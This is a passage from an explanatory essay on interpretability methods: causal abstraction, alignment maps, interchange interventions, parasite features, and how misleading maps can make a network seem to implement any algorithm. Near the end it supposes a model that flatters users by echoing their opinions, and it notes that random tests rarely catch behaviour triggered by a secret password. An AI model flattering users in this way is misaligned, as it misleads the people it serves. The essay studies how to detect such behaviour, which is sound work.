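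The best units may also differ from one part of a network to another. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition is likely in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, but not in MLP neurons. Overlapping directions everywhere would cause too much interference, and the residual stream needs compression much more than MLP neurons do. If this is right, a short account of a whole model might need neurons in some places and learned directions in others.

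Practical tests have not produced a clear winner either. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods do. The neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but generally better than keyword search.

### Separating structure from labels

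A network's parts can have a short mathematical description and still be hard for people to understand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) therefore counts two lengths. Representation complexity, which it calls objective, is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and how they connect. Interpretation complexity, which it calls subjective, is the number of bits needed to match those parts to concepts a person already has.

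Gauderis and colleagues also require that the explanations of the parts combine into an explanation of the whole, and that they be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what each part does, within a chosen tolerance. "A mathematical function" is a true description of a part, but it isn't detailed enough. Because the complete network is available, they set a limit on the errors and look for the shortest explanation within it, rather than adding the errors to the total as a two-part code would.

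Under their parsimony criterion, a new way of dividing the network is an improvement only if it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation. Suppose replacing neurons with learned features shortens the structural description by 20,000 bits but requires 30,000 more bits of labels. The explanation is then 10,000 bits longer overall. For a reader who already has concepts for many of the features, the labels might add only 15,000 bits, making the explanation 5,000 bits shorter.

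Gauderis and colleagues want a computer to do the search, but a computer can't easily measure what a person finds understandable. They propose a code for the structure that gives short codewords to arrangements people are likely to understand, such as sparse ones. If shorter codewords always go with easier interpretation, every compression also improves the explanation. The theorem is correct, but someone has to choose the code by guessing what human readers will understand, so the "objective" length contains the same kind of judgment as the subjective one.

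Their results don't depend on networks being understandable, and they say that if no simpler interpretation exists, a search with such a code won't find any compression. That failure would be informative if the code tracks what people understand, but the paper doesn't test experimentally whether any code does.

### Units that recur across networks

One reply is that researchers can take the vocabulary from the networks. If the same units keep appearing in separately trained networks, they are unlikely to be an accident of one network or an invention of one researcher. They also keep explanations short, because one definition works for many networks, as with "wants".

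Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, provide some evidence on whether networks solve a task by the same method. Their test doesn't require first working out what the method is. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task, so the variants should still work in the same way. Then they compare the internal representations of the models and variants. A score near 1 means that the representations don't reveal which model a variant came from, and a score of 0 means that they always do.

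To check the test, they built networks by hand that detect whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks used six methods, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting. Pairs of networks that used different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of a sorting network and a counting network scored 0.01. The score therefore seems to reflect how similar two methods are.

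They then tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families, although the models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Scores between the families averaged 0.13.

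The agreement within families supports the hope that results from a small model will apply to a large one. It is weaker evidence that the units are natural, because models in a family share a design and much of their training. The comparison also tests only whether one model's representations can be stretched and rotated into another's. It doesn't take into account which neuron or direction does which job, so two models could score highly without having a single neuron in common.

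The test of recurrence also can't determine how specific the basic terms should be. Cammarata trained versions of one image model over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that people could make sense of the neurons in all of them. But where a small version has one neuron for cars, a large one has many neurons for particular kinds of car. Larger SAE dictionaries likewise contain narrower features. "Car" could therefore recur in every small network and "sports car" in every large one, and both would pass the test.

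Features can also recur because of the method used to find them. Two SAEs with the same dictionary size and penalty, run on the same text, may find similar features partly because of this shared setup. Buckner's two tests, comparing many kinds of network and intervening on the feature, would be more convincing if researchers also varied the method and the training data.

Descriptions of behavior also rank above descriptions of circuits when judged by whether they recur across models, because GPT-2 and Pythia models both complete the sentence with "Mary" but use different circuits.

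## Translating between a network's states and the terms of an explanation

To check whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm, researchers have to specify which of its internal states correspond to which step. They do this with an alignment map, a function that translates those states into the algorithm's variables. The map also has to be described, and its description can be far longer than the algorithm's.

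### Swapping internal states

In the hierarchical equality task, someone sees two pairs of objects and answers yes if both pairs match or if neither does. Two diamonds and two circles get a yes. Two diamonds followed by a circle and a square get a no. A short algorithm for the task has three steps:

1. Compare the first two objects and store the result, "same" or "different", as B₁.
2. Compare the last two objects and store the result as B₂.
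3. Answer yes if B₁ and B₂ agree.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network for this task, which is slightly simplified here. The inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1. Four neurons compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃, and replace any negative result with 0. Let a be the sum of the first two neurons and b the sum of the last two, so a is 0 if x₁ and x₂ are the same and 1 if they differ. The rest of the network computes |a − b| − 0.99(a + b) and outputs yes if the result is zero or less.

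The alignment map here is simple. The first two neurons stand for B₁, which is "same" when their values are equal, and the last two stand for B₂.

To test the map, we first run the network on the input (1, 0, 1, 1). The first pair differs and the second matches, so the network outputs no. We then run it on (0, 0, 1, 0) and record the first two neurons, which are both 0. Finally, we run the original input again, but overwrite the first two neurons with the recorded values. Now a and b are both 0, and the network outputs yes. The algorithm predicts this, because replacing B₁ with "same" makes it equal to B₂.

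Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. The 16 possible inputs allow 256 swaps for B₁, and the network's output matches the prediction after all of them. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if it leaves out details of the network but correctly predicts the effects of changing the network's states.

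Swaps can distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answers. When each xᵢ is 0 or 1, an algorithm that compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄ is also right for all 16 inputs. But the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both leave all four neurons at 0, and x₁ matches x₃ only in the first, so no translation of these neurons can recover that comparison.

In trained networks, groups of neurons rarely correspond so neatly to an algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers could not match groups of neurons in a trained network to the two comparisons, but succeeded after rotating the activations, which means replacing them with an equal number of weighted sums. To make a swap, they rotate the activations, exchange the numbers assigned to B₁, reverse the rotation, and run the rest of the network. A method called distributed alignment search finds the rotation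 by training it to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions. The researchers then measure accuracy on swaps not used in training.

### Any algorithm in any network

A rotation is a very limited kind of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that a perfect map then exists between any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

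1. The inputs are countable, which means that one could put them in a numbered list, as with sentences.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, with at least one left over in every layer.
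5. The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

Swaps could rule out an algorithm in the four-neuron example because that network does not satisfy the second assumption. Sutter and colleagues show that language models with random weights almost certainly satisfy it, ignoring rounding.

In the proof, the map itself runs the algorithm. Because the activations identify the input, the map can run the algorithm on that input and store B₁ and B₂ as separate numbers, while the leftover neurons record everything else. After a swap, the map computes the algorithm's new output and translates back to activations that make the network produce it. The network contributes little beyond a record of the input and a way to produce each output.

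Sutter and colleagues went further than the theorem by testing networks that could not do the task. For indirect object identification, the task with the sentences about John and Mary, they used an algorithm with one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The algorithm answers with the other person. They trained small reversible neural networks to serve as the maps. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, even though these models had random weights and had learned nothing about English.

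They also trained a small network, with 16 neurons per layer, on hierarchical equality. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm with two comparisons fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer stores the comparisons separately there. With the more powerful maps, accuracy did not fall, so those results gave no such evidence about where the network stores its variables. The most complex map still scored over 80% on a version of the network with random weights.

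One algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map. It copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in a single step. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for it in any network that meets the assumptions, and further experiments suggested that the hidden states do identify the first object. Sutter and colleagues therefore attribute the result to the limited size of their mapping network. So an algorithm can still fail the test in practice, but possibly only because the maps tried were too small.

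An unrestricted map moves complexity from the explanation into the translation, much as the predicate "grue" moves it from a hypothesis into the vocabulary. The algorithm therefore remains three lines long whichever network it supposedly describes. Even a modest map can take many bits to specify. Naming one neuron among 1,024 takes 10 bits, while specifying one direction in the space of 1,024 activations takes 1,023 numbers, or 7,161 bits at 7 bits each.

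### Charging for the map

The obvious reply is to add the length of the map to the length of the explanation. The experiments partly support this, because simple maps become more accurate as a network learns. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model begins to complete the sentences correctly at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer mapping network is almost perfectly accurate throughout training, even before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reach perfect accuracy only later, and linear maps come close only in the fully trained model.

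The complexity of the map therefore carries information about the network. This comparison also depends less on vocabulary than most, because training changes the network but not the algorithm or the kinds of map used.

But a penalty on length alone would not exclude the map in the theorem. With a finite set of inputs, a short program could try each one until it found the input that produced the observed activations, run the algorithm on it, and search for activations that lead to the desired answer. A few thousand bits might be enough, and the same program would work for nearly any network and algorithm. It would be far too slow to use, like the planner that searches every game of Go. A useful penalty must also cover computation, or apply only to a restricted kind of map. Counting the layers of a mapping network roughly does both.

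Someone must also decide how much accuracy an extra bit of map should buy. Suppose a linear map takes 840 bits and predicts 90% of swaps correctly, while a nonlinear map takes 35,000 bits and predicts 99%. If the outputs are yes or no, a two-part code gives these totals:

| Swaps tested | Linear map (bits) | Nonlinear map (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,530 | 35,808 |
| 100,000 | 47,740 | 43,079 |

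The totals are equal at about 88,000 swaps. Any input can supply states for any other, so 300 inputs are enough for 90,000 swaps. Researchers can therefore make the map's length matter as little as they like without collecting new inputs. Writing the maps' numbers with 14 bits instead of 7 would raise the crossover to about 176,000 swaps, and a language with built-in reversible networks would bring it back down.

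Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to make this trade-off. They note that researchers had the same argument about probes, classifiers that read a concept from a network's activations. A powerful probe may itself learn the concept instead of finding it in the network. One proposal was to train probes by minimum description length, but nobody settled the argument.

Testing the map on new kinds of input doesn't require an exchange rate. When trained on one set of names and tested on another, the map had low accuracy on the John and Mary task. It had apparently learned what to do with particular names. This low accuracy is better evidence against the map than its length is, though a map can pass such a test and still mislead.

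### Parasite features

Linear maps can also find variables that a network does not use, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* (2026). In their first example, a language model matches verbs to subjects correctly, writing "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". Suppose someone adds a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before, but a linear map can make the neuron appear to control the verb.

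For example, each state can be described by two values, the gender neuron's and the one along the model's own direction for grammatical number. The model makes the verb plural when the second value is positive. "The man" has the state (−1, −1) and "the woman" has (1, −1), so both get "is" because the second value is negative. A linear map can define a variable that is read from the gender neuron alone, but overwriting that variable changes both values equally. Moving its value for "the woman" into the sentence about the man adds 2 to each, so the state becomes (1, 1) and the model writes "are". The swap reads gender from the gender neuron and also writes it to the number direction, a path that the model never uses.

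The researchers call such a variable a parasite feature. They proved that linear maps can create a parasite feature whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output, even if the two directions are unrelated. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

They then found parasite features in real models. Their maps rotated all the activations, then applied a linear transformation to just two of the resulting numbers. In Pythia-1b, such a map made the subject's gender strongly affect whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

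Strictly, the rule that women take plural verbs cannot pass the full test. Replacing a sentence's state with itself changes nothing, so the model still writes "is" after "the woman", where the rule predicts "are". The researchers used a weaker test, measuring how far swaps shifted the odds between the verbs.

Two-digit addition is a more worrying case, because Llama 3.1 8B already solves over 99% of these problems and the proposed variable is plausible. The variable records whether to carry a 1 from the ones to the tens. If the model uses this variable, moving the "no carry" state from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in this model, but the slightly more flexible maps found one that passed the swap test with high accuracy.

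Three further checks suggest that it was a parasite:

- The direction that separated problems with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by 10. In a similar analysis of ordinary verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced their own verbs.
- Deleting the two dimensions that the map had found left the model's accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% before. Models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this is strong evidence but not proof that the model does not need them.
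- The same method could make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. Nobody thinks that the model adds 3 to a sum when it carries.

The model may still represent the carry in some other way, perhaps a nonlinear one.

Including the map in the description length would hardly have helped. The extra transformation of two numbers is a table of four numbers, which takes 28 bits at 7 bits each, while raising accuracy from 95% to 96% in a test with 10,000 yes/no swaps saves about 440 bits. Testing on new words does not always expose a parasite either. In another experiment, the researchers made the topic of a sentence, food or entertainment, control whether Llama judged its sentiment as positive or negative. The test sentences used words that had not appeared in training, yet swaps between topics made the intended answer about 37 times as likely relative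 to the other one.

Limiting how much a map can amplify differences might exclude some parasites, because the proof relies on amplifying a small difference until it crosses the boundary between outputs. Sun and Toneva define a representation using linear maps with such a limit, though for other reasons.

### Control and explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept that unrestricted maps make every suitable network implement every algorithm, but they still defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means to implement an algorithm. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under some permitted class of translations. Even a bizarre translation gives the person using it real control, since they can use it to work out how to change the network's states and what output will follow. Geiger and colleagues find it hard to see what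 more an explanation could offer someone who wants to explain only one completely specified behavior of one network.

People usually also want to know what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs, or after further training. Suppose a child can do the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows too. An algorithm that depends on a map built around particular shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

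Geiger and colleagues therefore distinguish between whether a network implements an algorithm and whether the algorithm explains the network well. They expect a map to support predictions when it uses states native to how the network works. Some evidence suggests that linear maps often do. Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that variables located with such maps helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

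This defense is reasonable, but it makes "the network implements this algorithm" a much weaker claim than most people would think. Anyone who presents that claim as a discovery about the network also has to defend the map.

Some changes to the map are harmless. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) considers networks in which a separate block of activations represents each concept. Rewriting the numbers inside a block in any reversible way, or moving activations to new positions, preserves every causal abstraction built on the blocks if one keeps track of where each block went. Every other reversible change breaks at least one such abstraction.

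For example, two separate variables x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, can be rewritten as y₁, which is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 otherwise, and y₂, which equals x₂. This loses no information, but setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, and recovering x₁ requires both numbers. So once researchers have grouped the activations into blocks, the choice of numbers within each block is only a matter of language. The grouping is a claim about the network, even though researchers have to choose it.

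*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than thirty ways to score explanations on ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and a computer processor. Each system had a correct explanation and deliberately broken ones. Minimum description length was one of the scores based on how well an explanation fits ordinary observations. None of these scores reliably detected the broken explanations, some of which fitted the observations as well as the correct ones did. Scores based on interventions did best.

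Perfect interchange intervention accuracy was not enough either, because it checks only the final output. The algorithm's other variables may have the wrong values along the way. Méloux and colleagues propose a score called causal abstraction error, which averages the differences between the variables that the explanation predicts and those that the map reads from the system after random interventions. They describe three safeguards against gerrymandered maps:

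- Each part of the system can belong to only one variable of the explanation.
- The test also disturbs the parts that the explanation leaves out, to check that they really don't matter.
- Some interventions change several variables at once, which can expose interactions that single changes miss.

They say that these safeguards reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, because someone can still make a map complicated enough to pass. Disturbing the omitted parts might well expose the carry parasite, since the parts that actually do the carrying are probably among them. Rare errors are harder to find because, if an explanation is wrong for a fraction p of cases, the number of random interventions needed to detect the error is proportional to 1/p. This test would therefore almost never find a network's response to a secret 40-bit password.

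### What a mentalistic account needs from a map

The explanation "It wants to please users" can be a causal abstraction of a network without describing anything inside it. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) points out that a network's input-output pairs form a causal abstraction with two variables, one for the input and one for the output. An account that only predicts answers can have this form, so it needs no map of the network's internal states.

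To describe the network, the account has to name something between input and output. One version has a variable for the model's estimate of the user's opinion and another for the model's goal. Geiger and colleagues give three conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing.

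Reading the user's opinion from the model's activity would meet only the condition about information. Arghal and colleagues' reconstructed maps of the grid are the same kind of evidence. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers could copy the state from a conversation with a supporter of a tax into one with an opponent. The model should then start praising the tax and change its other answers to suit a supporter, such as which articles it recommends. The swap should also work for opinions that weren't used to find the map. Deleting the state should make the flattery less accurate. A parasite feature could pass the first swap but would probably fail the deletion test.

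Beliefs can be false, so a state that represents the model's belief about a user's opinion should be wrong when the model misreads the user. If a user praises the tax sarcastically and the model takes the praise literally, the state should encode support for the tax, and the model should flatter that view. A variable that always matched the user's real opinion, even when the model's answers did not, would be a poor candidate for the model's belief.

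Swaps can also provide evidence about goals. Suppose a model tries to please users in some conversations and to be accurate in others, and swapping one internal state between the two kinds of conversation changes its answers on many topics as predicted. This counts against the explanation that the model has no goals and its planner does not depend on the reward, since changing the reward would then have no effect. Keeping that explanation would require treating the state as part of the planner.

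However, swaps don't rule out the reversed pair of planner and reward. A map that translates the state into a reward could equally translate it into the negative of that reward, which changes only the numbers inside a block. Swaps can therefore show that some state functions as a goal, but not whether the model wants to please users or wants to annoy them and plans badly.

The translation makes the account longer. If the model has 1,024 activations per layer and each variable needs its own direction, the two directions take 14,322 bits. This brings the 200-bit account to 14,522 bits, while the circuit-level account stays at 1,500 because it already includes the names of the parts it describes. The same directions may help explain many of the model's other behaviors, so those explanations could share the added bits, but a second network would need a new map even if the definition of "wants"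 stayed the same.
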